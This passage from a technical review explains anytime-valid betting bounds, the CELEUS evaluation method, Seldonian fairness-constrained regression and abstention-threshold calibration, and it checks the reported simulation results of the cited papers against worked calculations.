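A more efficient approach treats the evaluation as a series of bets. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a game in which a statistician bets against a proposed value of a mean. If the proposed value is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence that the value is wrong.

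To test whether the harm rate is 3% or more, the bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each output, stakes some share s of it on the output being harmless. A harmful output loses the stake. A harmless one pays s × 0.03/0.97 of current wealth. At a harm rate of 3%, the expected change is 0.97 × s × 0.03/0.97 − 0.03 × s = 0, and at any higher rate it is negative. The bettor may change s in the light of earlier outputs, as long as they set it before seeing the next one. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's notation, wealth after t outputs is

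K(m) = product over i = 1, …, t of (1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − m)),

where m is the proposed rate, Xᵢ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and λᵢ is the bet, here −s/(1 − m).

By Ville's inequality (1939), if the bettor's expected wealth never grows and their wealth never goes below zero, the probability that their wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. A bettor could choose to stop on reaching 20. If this happened with a probability above 5%, their average final wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, their starting wealth, which is impossible in a game that doesn't favour them. The inequality is useful here because it holds however many times the evaluator looks at the results.

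Here is how many prompts the evaluator needs with two constant stakes, compared with the invalid rule from the example:

| Harmful outputs so far | Repeated Clopper-Pearson | Stake everything | Stake two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 147 |
| 1 | 157 | never | 202 |
| 2 | 208 | never | 257 |

Staking everything multiplies wealth by 1/0.97 for each harmless output, so wealth passes 20 after 99 harmless outputs, which is also when Clopper-Pearson first permits a certificate. One harmful output reduces wealth to zero permanently, which removes the extra chances that pushed the error to 9.3%. It also makes the strategy a poor one, because a model with a harm rate of 1%, well below the limit, would pass only 37% of the time.

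Of all constant stakes, betting two thirds of current wealth on each prompt makes wealth grow fastest if the true harm rate is 1%. Each harmful output then divides wealth by three. A model with a 1% harm rate eventually passes, after about 326 prompts on average. At a harm rate of 3%, the probability of ever passing is between 4.9% and 5%, which is almost all of the error the rule allows.

To get an upper bound rather than a yes/no certificate, the evaluator plays one game for every candidate rate, using the same outputs. They discard a candidate once the wealth in its game reaches 20, and the bound is the highest rate left. This bound can fall below the true rate only if the wealth in the game against the true rate reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to 5% over the whole run. For a two-sided interval, the evaluator divides the starting wealth in each game between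 bets that the average is higher than the candidate rate and bets that it is lower. The method also works with a single look at a fixed sample, for example to choose the threshold at which a system abstains.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, uses the standard terms "e-value" for a bettor's winnings in such a game and "e-process" for a version updated after each observation. An e-process starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops, for every population that fits the hypothesis. The intervals derived from it are called a confidence sequence, or "anytime-valid". This protection makes the intervals wider, but Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, estimate that one of their sequences stays within twice the width of the ordinary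 normal interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. They note that methods built for a planned series of looks, as in clinical trials, give tighter intervals but don't allow continuous monitoring.

### CELEUS

*CELEUS* (2026) applies betting to language-model benchmarks where the questions are available but checking each answer is expensive. To reduce the number of answers that need checking, it gives every question in a fixed pool an easily computed surrogate score, usually with help from a smaller model, and tends to pick the questions where that score is expected to be most wrong.

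Picking questions unevenly would bias a plain average. At each step CELEUS therefore computes

signal = (known losses + surrogate scores of the remaining questions)/N + (loss − surrogate score of the chosen question)/(N · q),

where N is the size of the pool, a loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and q is the probability with which the method chose this question. Dividing by q cancels the uneven selection, so the signal's expected value is the average loss over the pool, even if the surrogate scores are bad. Bad scores only make the signal noisier and the evaluation longer. The method bets on this signal and keeps the candidate values whose wealth has never reached the threshold.

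Half of the 5% error allowance covers this step. The other half covers a Hoeffding margin for the difference between the pool and the population it was drawn from. The margin depends on the pool size N, so it doesn't shrink as the evaluator labels more of the pool. With 1,000 prompts it is 4.7 percentage points, so the evaluator could never certify a harm rate below 3%, even after checking every output.

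*CELEUS* uses a synthetic population in which each question belongs to a hidden group. The groups have error probabilities evenly spaced from 10% to 90%, and a question's embedding (the list of numbers that represents its text) carries no information about its group. This is a hard case for an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which uses embeddings to divide the pool into parts whose questions have similar losses. Cer-Eval learns the division from the same losses that it then uses to measure variation within each part, so the parts look more uniform than they are and its intervals are too narrow.

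Each method stopped when its interval was at most five percentage points wide. The synthetic miss rates come from 50 runs of 1,000 trials. The real evaluations used a sentiment task (SST-2), exam questions (MMLU) and news classification (AG News), each with six pairs of surrogate and evaluated models and 50 random seeds per pair. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| Method | Synthetic | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
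|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cer-Eval | 16.1% (15.8–16.4) | – | – | – |
| Standard betting interval | 3.0% (2.9–3.2) | 1.3% (0.5–3.4) | 0.7% (0.2–2.4) | 0.7% (0.2–2.4) |
| CELEUS, no surrogate | 3.0% (2.9–3.2) | 0% (0–1.3) | 0% (0–1.3) | 0% (0–1.3) |
| CELEUS | 2.1% (2.0–2.3) | 0% (0–1.3) | 0% (0–1.3) | 1.3% (0.5–3.4) |
| CELEUS, selecting by true errors | 2.8% (2.7–3.0) | 0% (0–1.3) | 0% (0–1.3) | 0% (0–1.3) |

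Cer-Eval clearly fails on this population, but its 16.1% doesn't measure the effect of repeated looks alone, because reusing losses would narrow the intervals even with one look. The figures for the real benchmarks pool six model pairs. CELEUS's 1.3% on AG News is four misses in 300 runs, and if all four came from one pair's 50 runs, that pair's miss rate would be 8%.

CELEUS needed a median of 3,156 labels on SST-2, compared with 6,889 for the standard betting interval, and it needed 60% fewer on MMLU and 62% fewer on AG News. In a safety experiment with 99,442 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, it needed 529 evaluations instead of about 746. The authors chose one setting for that experiment after trying five on the same pool, so the result may overstate the reduction. Ten runs are also too few to measure a miss rate.

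### Checking the whole run

The coverage results in this work carry the caveat that a test at one stopping rule "does not establish simultaneous coverage over all rounds". Howard and colleagues prove that a sequence of intervals has 95% coverage at all times simultaneously if and only if it has at least 95% coverage under every possible stopping rule. A simulation that stops at a given width tests only one of those rules. That rule is a fairly lenient test because, when the true average is near 50%, as in the synthetic population, an interval's width reveals little about whether it lies too high or too low.

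Stopping once an upper bound is low enough is a much more demanding test of the bound. If the true harm rate is exactly 3%, an evaluator who waits for a bound below 3% stops only when the bound falls below the true rate, so the bound they report is wrong. The proof behind CELEUS covers this case, but the reported simulations don't test it.

A small change to the usual simulation can test whether a bound holds when an evaluation can stop early. In each trial, the experimenter draws a sequence as long as the longest evaluation anyone might run, computes the bound after every output, and records a miss if any of those bounds is below the true value. In the three-look example, Clopper-Pearson passes with a miss rate of 4.97% if the experimenter checks only at the 208th prompt, but the miss rate is 9.3% if the experimenter checks the whole run up to that point.

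*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tests a betting certificate of AI agents' reliability this way. It simulated 8,000 streams of 500 tasks with a success rate exactly at the 80% limit and counted the streams in which wealth ever reached 20. The highest share among six betting strategies was 4.71%, with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. This share can only rise with longer streams, so the result covers evaluations of up to 500 tasks.

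Howard and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations each and plotted how many confidence sequences had missed the true value at least once by each point. One method, which uses an estimated variance in a formula that assumes the variance is known, kept its error rate within the limit for a fair coin but not for an event with a probability of 1%. Tests of whether a bound holds throughout a run therefore also need to include populations with low harm rates.

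For a betting bound, the experimenter can save time by simulating only the game against the true value, because the bound excludes that value exactly when the game's wealth reaches 20. This tests the bets but not the code that turns wealth into an interval. CELEUS checks about 2,000 candidate values instead of a continuous range, so the interval it reports can be narrower than the exact one if a value that should be kept lies between two grid points. The paper describes a safer version that rejects whole cells of the grid, but the experiments didn't use it. To catch errors in the interval code, the experimenter has to check the reported interval in the simulation.

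Even a bound that passes a whole-run test limits the chance of a false certificate to 5% only if the evaluator counts every prompt. An evaluator who abandons a losing run and starts again with a wealth of 1 adds another 5% chance of a false certificate each time. Five such attempts on a model at the limit can produce one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

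## A regression algorithm that tests its own fairness

The bounds so far describe existing systems, but a training algorithm can also compute a bound on the model it has just fitted and release the model only if the bound is low enough. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues built such an algorithm for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They tested it on job applicants drawn from a population they had specified completely, and reran the experiment for a revised paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019. The example is simple enough that readers can check most of the results by hand.

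### The Seldonian requirement

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the training dataset, a(D) is the model that the algorithm a produces from it, and g is a user-chosen measure of bad behaviour, scaled so that any value above zero is unacceptable. Only D is random. A given model either breaks this limit or doesn't, so the probability describes how often the algorithm would return a model that breaks it if run on many datasets from the same population. The requirement keeps this probability, called the unsafe-return rate, at or below δ.

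The algorithm may return "No Solution Found" instead of a model, because a small dataset could otherwise make the requirement impossible to meet. This result counts as safe. (The 2017 paper reverses the inequality in this condition, and the 2019 version corrects it.) An algorithm that always refuses to return a model therefore satisfies the requirement, as Thomas and colleagues point out. Refusing is acceptable when an older method can stay in use, but some applications need a decision every time.

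### The résumé population

Each applicant belongs to group A or group B with equal probability. Their aptitude Y is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in group A or −1 in group B. Their résumé score X is Y plus standard normal noise. The algorithm has to find a line ŷ = θ₁X + θ₂ that predicts aptitude from the score alone, although its training data also includes each applicant's group.

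Thomas and colleagues measure unfairness as the average prediction error in group A minus the average prediction error in group B. The score has the same mean as the aptitude in each group, so the average error is θ₁ + θ₂ − 1 in group A and −θ₁ + θ₂ + 1 in group B. The intercept cancels, and the unfairness is

d = 2θ₁ − 2.

The user's limit is |d| ≤ 0.1, which only slopes from 0.95 to 1.05 meet.

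Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, misses this range by a lot. Its slope approaches the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Across both groups, Y has variance 2, half of it from the difference between the group means. The noise raises the variance of X to 3 and leaves the covariance at 2, so the slope is 2/3 and the unfairness is −0.67. On average, the line predicts a third of a point too little for group A and a third of a point too much for group B. More data doesn't help, because least squares converges to this line.

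A fair line has to be less accurate than the least-squares line. With the intercept at zero, the mean squared error is 3θ₁² − 4θ₁ + 2, which is 0.67 at the least-squares slope and 0.91 at a slope of 0.95, the most accurate slope that counts as fair.

A more flexible model would not solve the problem either. An appendix to the 2017 paper says that 2X/3 is the best of all possible predictors, but it is only the best linear predictor. The best predictor overall is the curve X/2 + ½ tanh(X/2). Its unfairness is about −0.65, so the paper is still right that the unfairness does not come from using a straight line.

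### Splitting the data and testing the candidate

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Split the training data at random, with 20% as candidate data and 80% as safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one line, the candidate, that has a low squared error and looks likely to pass the test in step 4.
3. Use the safety data to compute an upper bound on the candidate's unfairness |d|.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0.1. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

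In step 3, the algorithm pairs each group A applicant in the safety data with one from group B and subtracts the group B applicant's prediction error from the group A applicant's. The resulting differences Z are independent and have mean d. The algorithm computes an upper bound for d and another for −d, each with an allowed miss rate of δ/2, and takes the larger.

Thomas and colleagues tried two kinds of bound. One is Hoeffding's, which needs to know the range within which Z can vary. The other is Student's t bound, which estimates the variation from the data:

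Z̄ + t · s/√k,

where Z̄ is the average of k differences, s is their sample standard deviation, and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The t quantile is larger than the corresponding normal one to allow for the error in s. With five observations the one-sided 95% value is 2.13 instead of 1.645, but with thousands there is almost no difference. The bound is exact if the observations are normally distributed and approximate otherwise, so the authors call the algorithm that uses it "quasi-Seldonian".

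Halving δ is unnecessary. Only the bound on d can miss a line whose unfairness is positive, and only the bound on −d can miss one whose unfairness is negative. With δ = 5%, halving therefore makes the combined miss rate at most 2.5%. Using the full 5% in each direction would still be valid, and the t version would then need about 30% fewer applicants for the same margin.

### The experiment

In each trial, the experimenters drew a training set, ran the algorithm and recorded whether it returned a line and whether that line broke the limit. They repeated this at many sample sizes with δ = 5%. The two papers report different numbers:

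| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per sample size | 2,000 | 200 |
| Unfair lines returned, Hoeffding version | none | none |
| Unsafe-return rate, t version | below 5% | below 5% |
| Applicants needed to return a line more often than not, Hoeffding version | about 500,000 | about 300,000 |
| The same, t version | about 1,500 | about 10,000 |

The 2017 figure for the t version does not fit the algorithm as the paper describes it. With 1,500 applicants, the safety data contain 1,200 people, or about 600 pairs. Near a slope of 1, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the margin is 1.96 × 1.41/√600 = 0.113. This exceeds the limit of 0.1 even if the observed unfairness is zero. The margin falls to 0.1 at about 1,900 applicants, and the algorithm needs more than that to pass regularly. With 10,000 applicants, the margin is 0.044, which makes the 2019 figure plausible.

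For comparison, the authors also ran least squares with a penalty for unfairness. A penalty weight of about 4.9 brings the average unfairness to the limit of 0.1, but finding that weight required more data than a user would have. The penalised method always returns a line, so on small datasets it often returned one whose unfairness exceeded the limit.

The simulation was an easy test of the t version in one respect, because the assumption that makes the algorithm only "quasi-Seldonian" is true in this population. For any fixed line, the prediction errors are normal, and so are the differences between them. The simulation therefore could not show what happens when the assumption is false. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian intervals had the same advantage when the accuracies were drawn from the prior that the intervals assumed.

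The assumption does fail for rare yes/no outcomes, where the t bound has the same weakness as the normal approximation. Both are zero when none of the outputs is harmful.

### Hoeffding's inequality and unbounded data

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded data, but normal data are unbounded. The algorithm's user supplies the range as an input, b. The 2017 paper gives no value for b and says only that scores and aptitudes "tend to be" between −3 and 3. In the 2019 version, Thomas and colleagues assume that all of them are in that interval, but in the population they specify, 2.3% of aptitudes and 8.1% of résumé scores are outside it.

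The interval suggests what b may have been. If X and Y are both between −3 and 3 and the slope is 1, each prediction error is between −6 and 6, and the difference between two errors is between −12 and 12, a range of 24. With 300,000 applicants, Hoeffding's margin is then 0.094. The candidate passes if its observed unfairness is within 0.006 of zero, which should happen about half the time. That agrees with the result reported in 2019.

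The printed instructions describe b as a bound on the range of prediction errors, which would be 12, but the algorithm applies b to differences between two errors. A user who follows the instructions could easily set b to 12, which would make the margin half of what the inequality requires.

The Hoeffding version is still valid in this population because the values being averaged are normal. The average of k normal values with standard deviation σ falls below its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−kt²/2σ²). Setting this equal to the allowed miss rate gives Hoeffding's formula with 2σ in place of b. For lines with a slope near 1, σ is about 1.41, so any b above 2.83 is large enough, and 24 is more than eight times that.

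The unnecessarily wide range also accounts for most of the data requirement. The margin reaches 0.1 at about 266,000 applicants with b = 24, about 3,700 with b = 2.83, and 1,900 with the t bound. Someone who doesn't know the population can't rely on a smaller b, because it is safe only if very large errors are as rare as they are in normal data.

### Unsafe returns and missed bounds

The algorithm's guarantee follows from the guarantee of its bound. Let U be the upper bound computed from the safety data. A return is unsafe only when the candidate's true unfairness |d| is above 0.1 and U is at most 0.1. In that case U < |d|, which is a miss, so the unsafe-return rate cannot exceed the miss rate. Because the candidate was chosen without the safety data, the miss rate is at most δ for each possible candidate, and therefore at most δ on average over the candidates that the algorithm chooses.

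A miss doesn't cause an unsafe return if the candidate is fair, or if the bound is too low but still above 0.1. An algorithm that always refuses has an unsafe-return rate of zero however bad its bound is. So does one that always proposes the line ŷ = X, which has no unfairness. A low unsafe-return rate can therefore come from a good bound, frequent refusals or candidates with little unfairness, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

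A second experiment by the same group shows how much cautious candidates can contribute. UMass Amherst's programming tutorial *Plotting* uses a population in which X is standard normal and Y is X plus noise. The user asks for a line with a mean squared error between 1.25 and 2.0, an artificial requirement that least squares usually breaks by being too accurate. The tutorial's algorithm uses the t bound with δ = 10% for each limit. The tutorial runs 1,000 trials at each of 12 sample sizes from 32 to 65,536. The algorithm returned an unsafe line in at most 0.5% of trials at any sample size, and with enough data it returned a line about 80% of the time.

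The way the algorithm chooses candidates accounts for much of why that 0.5% is so low, which makes it weaker evidence for the bound than it appears. In the general version that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019, a candidate must clear each limit on the candidate data by twice the margin required in the safety test. The tutorial puts 40% of the data into the candidate set and 60% into the safety set. If the standard error of the mean squared error is s on the safety data, it is s × √(60/40) = 1.22s on the candidate data. The search favours accurate lines, so the candidate ends up as close to the lower limit of 1.25 as the rule allows. On the candidate data, that is twice the safety test's margin of 1.28s, or 2.56s, above the limit. The candidate breaks the limit only if the candidate data overestimate its error by more than 2.56s, which is 2.09 of their own standard errors and has a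 probability of 1.8%.

With a large sample, even a safety test that approved every candidate would have an unsafe-return rate of about 1.8%, far below the allowed 10%. The same calculation predicts that the real test approves 79% of candidates, which matches the reported 80% or so.

The candidate rule has a similar effect in the résumé experiment. With 10,000 applicants, the unsafe-return rate of the t version is below 0.1% under a normal approximation. At that rate, the 200 trials of the 2019 experiment would most likely contain no unfair line at that sample size, and they would probably contain none even if the true rate were several times higher.

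To test the bound itself, the experimenter can skip the candidate search and give the safety test a fixed line just outside the limit, such as one with a slope slightly below 0.95. Each time the line passes, the bound has missed. With the 4,000 pairs that 10,000 applicants provide, the t version should pass this line in about 2.5% of trials. A much higher rate would reveal a fault in the bound that the full algorithm's results could hide. Recording misses for the candidates the algorithm actually chooses is less informative, because the bound is never smaller than its own margin. With 10,000 applicants, it therefore practically never misses for a line whose unfairness is below 0.04.

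An algorithm that always proposes the fixed line satisfies the requirement with δ = 5%, even though every line it returns is unfair, because it returns a line for only about 2.5% of datasets and refuses for the rest. The guarantee covers all datasets, including those that lead to a refusal, so a user who has received a model cannot conclude that it is safe with 95% probability. A developer who publishes only favourable evaluations creates the same problem. Reporting how often the algorithm returns a model, alongside the unsafe-return rate, lets readers calculate the share of returned models that are unsafe.

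### Why the test needs separate data

The proof assumes that the algorithm chooses its candidate without looking at the safety data. Suppose that an algorithm instead tests 20 unsafe candidates on that data and returns any that passes. If each passes with probability 5% and the results are independent, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If no two candidates ever pass on the same data, the probability reaches 20 × 5% = 100%. Thomas and colleagues state that, in general, when an algorithm may return any solution that appears safe at level δ, the chance that it returns an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of possible solutions.

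The résumé problem barely shows this effect, because unfairness depends on a single number, the slope. If the algorithm used all its data both to choose the line and to test it, it would pick the most accurate line that passes. That line would be unfair only if some slope below 0.95 passed the test. Lines with nearly equal slopes have nearly equal errors on the same data, so they tend to pass or fail together. The probability of an unfair choice would therefore stay near the 2.5% that applies to a single line at the limit. With many inputs, the search has many more ways to find a model that looks fair on one dataset by chance. Testing whether an algorithm's data split works therefore requires a population with more inputs than this one.

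If there are only a few candidates, an algorithm can divide δ among them instead of splitting the data, just as an evaluator can divide δ among several planned looks. Thomas and colleagues do this for a list of 27 insulin-dosing options. The method is impractical for lines because there are infinitely many of them.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step. More candidate data give a better line, and more safety data give a smaller margin. The 2017 and 2019 papers both use a 20/80 split between candidate and safety data. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40/60, but calls that choice arbitrary and the best division an open question.

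The split also protects only one attempt. If the algorithm returns no model and the user changes a setting and reruns it on the same data, the user is now using the safety data to choose among candidates. Repeating this until a model passes brings back the problem the split was meant to solve. The user can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ among them too.

### Student records and the Seldonian Toolkit

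Thomas and colleagues also applied the t version to the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. The limit on the difference in average error between women and men was 0.05 grade points. The difference was −0.28 for least squares, to the disadvantage of women, and 0.03 for the t version. The researchers trained the algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and it always returned a model. Any two training sets differ by only one student, so the runs are close to a single trial and provide almost no evidence about the unsafe-return rate.

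A classification experiment in the 2019 paper comes closer to a proper test. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. In each of 250 trials per sample size, the authors drew a training set from the records and used a larger set of the remaining students to judge whether the returned model was fair. The rate at which the Hoeffding and t versions returned unfair models stayed below 5% for every definition. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded the 5% limit under at least one definition, and on small training sets they often exceeded it even under definitions they were built for.

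The population in this experiment is the collection of records. The Seldonian Toolkit, the group's software for running such algorithms, similarly recommends that users with only one dataset resample it to approximate the truth. Because both approaches resample existing records, they can't test a bound against rare, very large errors if the records contain none.

The Toolkit plots the model's performance, the probability of returning a model, and the unsafe-return rate against the amount of training data. This lets readers see where the unsafe-return rate may be low because the algorithm did not return a model.

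A Seldonian Toolkit tutorial that reproduces the grades experiment uses 50 trials per sample size instead of 250 and notes that this only widens the uncertainty. For a 5% limit, however, 50 trials are too few to show that the algorithm meets the requirement, because at least 59 are needed even if none of them fails.

The Seldonian Toolkit's home page lists the group's later machine-checked proofs of the safety and fairness guarantees. Such proofs can rule out errors in the mathematical argument, but they don't check its assumptions, such as the range that a user supplies for Hoeffding's inequality.

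## Abstention thresholds and groups missing from the calibration data

A developer can also make a system safer by letting it decline to answer. Commonly, the system gives each input a risk score and answers only if the score is at or below a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold using labelled calibration data and promises that the error rate among answered inputs will not exceed a limit α. Trying many thresholds on the same data weakens this promise, just as a training algorithm weakens its guarantee by testing many candidate models and returning any that passes.

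Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often such guarantees hold. They studied the detection of faulty machines from sound and of AI-generated images, but began with a synthetic population simple enough to solve exactly.

### Choosing among 200 thresholds

Each trial has 200 calibration inputs, and their scores serve as the candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the developer computes an upper bound on the system's error rate on the calibration inputs it would answer. The developer then chooses the largest threshold whose bound is at most α. If no candidate passes, the system never answers, which counts as keeping the promise.

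Zhou and Wang compared four rules that differ only in the bound. The uncorrected rule uses the observed error rate with no margin, and the others use Hoeffding's bound, the Clopper-Pearson bound and a betting bound. These three guarantee that the true error rate exceeds α for at most a share δ of calibration datasets, here 10%. To allow for the search, they divide δ equally among the 200 candidates, which leaves 0.05% for each. An evaluator can divide δ among planned looks in the same way.

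This correction requires many more answered inputs. Even if the system makes no errors, a threshold can pass only if it answers at least this many calibration inputs:

| Budget α | Clopper-Pearson, one threshold | Clopper-Pearson, 200 thresholds | Hoeffding, 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 149 | about 1,520 |
| 10% | 22 | 73 | about 380 |
| 20% | 11 | 35 | about 95 |

With 200 calibration inputs, the Hoeffding rule therefore can't certify a budget of 10% or less even for a perfect detector.

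### The exact error rate

In the synthetic population, an input is an error with probability π. Its score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1.5 for errors and 0 for everything else. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t, the system answers a share πΦ(t − 1.5) of all inputs wrongly and a share (1 − π)Φ(t) correctly. The error rate among answered inputs is

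R(t) = πΦ(t − 1.5) / (πΦ(t − 1.5) + (1 − π)Φ(t)).

With π = 0.1, this is 4.9% at t = 1.3 and reaches 5% at t = 1.32, where the system answers 86% of inputs. Any larger threshold exceeds a 5% budget.

The uncorrected rule aims at this limit and lands on either side of it. About 172 of the 200 calibration inputs have scores below 1.32, and 8.6 of them are errors on average. The observed error rate is within 5% if there are at most eight errors, which happens about half the time. In that case, a slightly larger threshold usually passes too. The rule also gets further chances, because it takes the largest passing threshold and a lucky run of correct answers anywhere above the limit is enough. These are the results for a budget of 5%, with the exact limits for comparison:

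| π | Threshold at the limit | Answer rate at the limit | Mean answer rate, uncorrected rule | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 86% | 85% | 49% |
| 0.3 | −0.07 | 35% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.5 | −0.77 | 12% | 17% | 70% |

When errors are more common, the system must refuse more inputs to stay within the budget, which leaves fewer calibration inputs for estimating the error rate. With π = 0.5, only about 23 of the 200 calibration inputs fall below the limit. The observed rate is very noisy, and the rule answers considerably more inputs on average than the budget permits.

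Zhou and Wang drew 5,000 test inputs in each trial and counted a violation if the observed error rate among the answered ones was above α, although they could have scored every chosen threshold with the formula. This adds noise from the test sample to the variation they wanted to measure. With π = 0.1 and a budget of 10%, for example, R(t) is below 10% for every t, so no threshold can exceed the budget. They still report violations in 9% of trials for the uncorrected rule, all due to the test sample. The noise can also hide a real violation. With π = 0.5 and a budget of 5%, a threshold at the limit leaves about 580 of the 5,000 test inputs answered, so the observed error rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

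The paper says that, for the rules with a guarantee, a violation scored this way has a probability of at most δ. That doesn't follow, because the guarantee concerns the true error rate. A threshold with a true error rate just below the budget will exceed the budget on nearly half of all test samples. This has little effect on the paper's results, because those rules mostly chose thresholds with error rates far below the budget.

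Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, avoided test noise in a similar experiment on real data. They treated 2,000 requests to a voice assistant as the whole population, drew 10,000 calibration sets of 1,000 requests with replacement, and computed each chosen threshold's accuracy on all 2,000. When the system had to refuse some inputs to reach the promised accuracy, the uncorrected rule's threshold fell short of it in 39% to 53% of draws. It never fell short in the three cases where the system could have reached that accuracy while answering everything. Zhou and Wang's 9% would have been zero under this scoring.

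### No violations in 2,700 runs

The three rules with a guarantee produced no violations in 2,700 synthetic runs, 100 for each rule at each combination of three values of π and three budgets. Most of these runs could hardly have produced a violation, so they are weaker evidence than 2,700 equally informative trials, which would put the miss rate below about 0.1%.

In 15 of the 27 combinations, the mean answer rate was zero to three decimal places, so the system almost never answered. In five others, π was 0.1 and the budget was 10% or 20%, so the system could not exceed the budget at any threshold. The system answered more than 5% of inputs on average in only two of the remaining seven. Those two were the Clopper-Pearson and betting rules with π = 0.3 and a budget of 20%, and they probably ran on the same 100 datasets.

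With zero violations in 100 trials, the violation rate is below 2.95% at 95% confidence, well under the allowed 10%. The rules are valid at that setting, but very conservative. The system could have answered 83% of inputs within the 20% error budget, but it answered 48% under the Clopper-Pearson rule. A threshold with that answer rate has a true error rate of 7.7%.

Much of this caution comes from the correction. The model answers almost the same inputs at neighbouring thresholds, so their bounds tend to be wrong on the same datasets. Dividing δ by 200 therefore allows for far more separate chances of error than there are. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) notes that the correction typically gives an error probability much smaller than δ.

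Such a wide margin could also hide a fault in the code. A rule that broke the budget on 0.5% of datasets, ten times the share allotted to each threshold, would still have a 61% chance of showing no violations in 100 trials. A more sensitive test would use a single threshold just above the limit, like the unfair line in the résumé example. With the full δ of 10%, Clopper-Pearson should accept that threshold in a little under 10% of trials.

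Zhou and Wang report the answer rate next to the violation rate, so readers can see where a rule passed by rarely answering. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) also distinguishes settings in which no threshold was certified from settings in which a certified system had no test cases for measuring its error rate.

### Testing thresholds in order

Learn then Test describes how to search many thresholds without dividing δ among them. The developer starts with the strictest threshold and moves towards looser ones, testing each at the full δ and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can return a threshold that breaks the budget only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. With a budget of 10%, a threshold then needs 22 error-free answers to pass, instead of 73.

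The developer has to fix the order in which thresholds are tested before seeing the calibration data. They also have to skip thresholds at which the model answers too few inputs to pass even with no errors, since the procedure would otherwise stop immediately. In Zhou and Wang's population the error rate always rises with the threshold, so the natural order is from strict to loose.

In Brom and Weigang's main experiment, this method failed to meet its guarantee in at most 3.2% of draws, within the allowed 5%. One model had to be 99% accurate on the Portuguese requests it answered. The method let it answer 338 in 1,000, while the uncorrected rule let it answer 848 but failed to meet the guarantee in 39% of draws.

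Brom and Weigang also tried a Bayesian bound with a uniform prior, which is close to Clopper-Pearson. They kept the loosest threshold that passed anywhere, without correcting for the search. This method clearly exceeded the allowed 5% in only one of 190 evaluations, at 5.5%, while the uncorrected rule, which uses no bound, clearly exceeded it in 147. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a bound at all, although only the ordered search has a proof.

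In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) found that the ordered search with Hoeffding's bound raised the answer rate from 73.8% to 94.0% on an intent-classification task with a 10% budget. However, this budget limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, rather than as a share of the inputs answered. A system that answers a fifth of its inputs and gets 40% of those wrong would meet the budget with a rate of 8%, although a user who sees only the answers would experience an error rate of 40%.

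For yes/no errors, Zhou and Wang found that Clopper-Pearson gives a tighter bound than betting, although Basu states that the betting bound is provably tighter. With a true error rate of 10% and 200 observations, the average bound was 14.3% for Clopper-Pearson, 15.6% for betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding.

All of these methods assume independent calibration inputs. *ThinkJev* (2026) applies the ordered search to a decision model and counts variants of one template as a single observation when computing the Clopper-Pearson bound.

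### Promises that hold only on average

Learn then Test guarantees that the error rate will be within the budget for at least 1 − δ of calibration datasets. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives the same kind of guarantee for systems that return a set of possible answers, provided that the loss never rises as the sets grow. Despite its similar name, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a much weaker guarantee, because it bounds the expected loss on the next input, averaged over calibration datasets as well as inputs. A method can therefore meet a 5% bound on average even if half of all calibrations produce a system with a 10% error rate.

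Conformal risk control picks the least cautious setting λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The extra B acts as one imaginary observation with the worst outcome. This is enough to control the average, but its effect shrinks as n grows, so with plenty of data the method aims almost exactly at the limit, as the uncorrected threshold rule does. In an example about finding tumours in images, with a limit of 0.1, the loss over 1,000 random splits had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114. If those losses were roughly normal, about 45% of them were over the limit.

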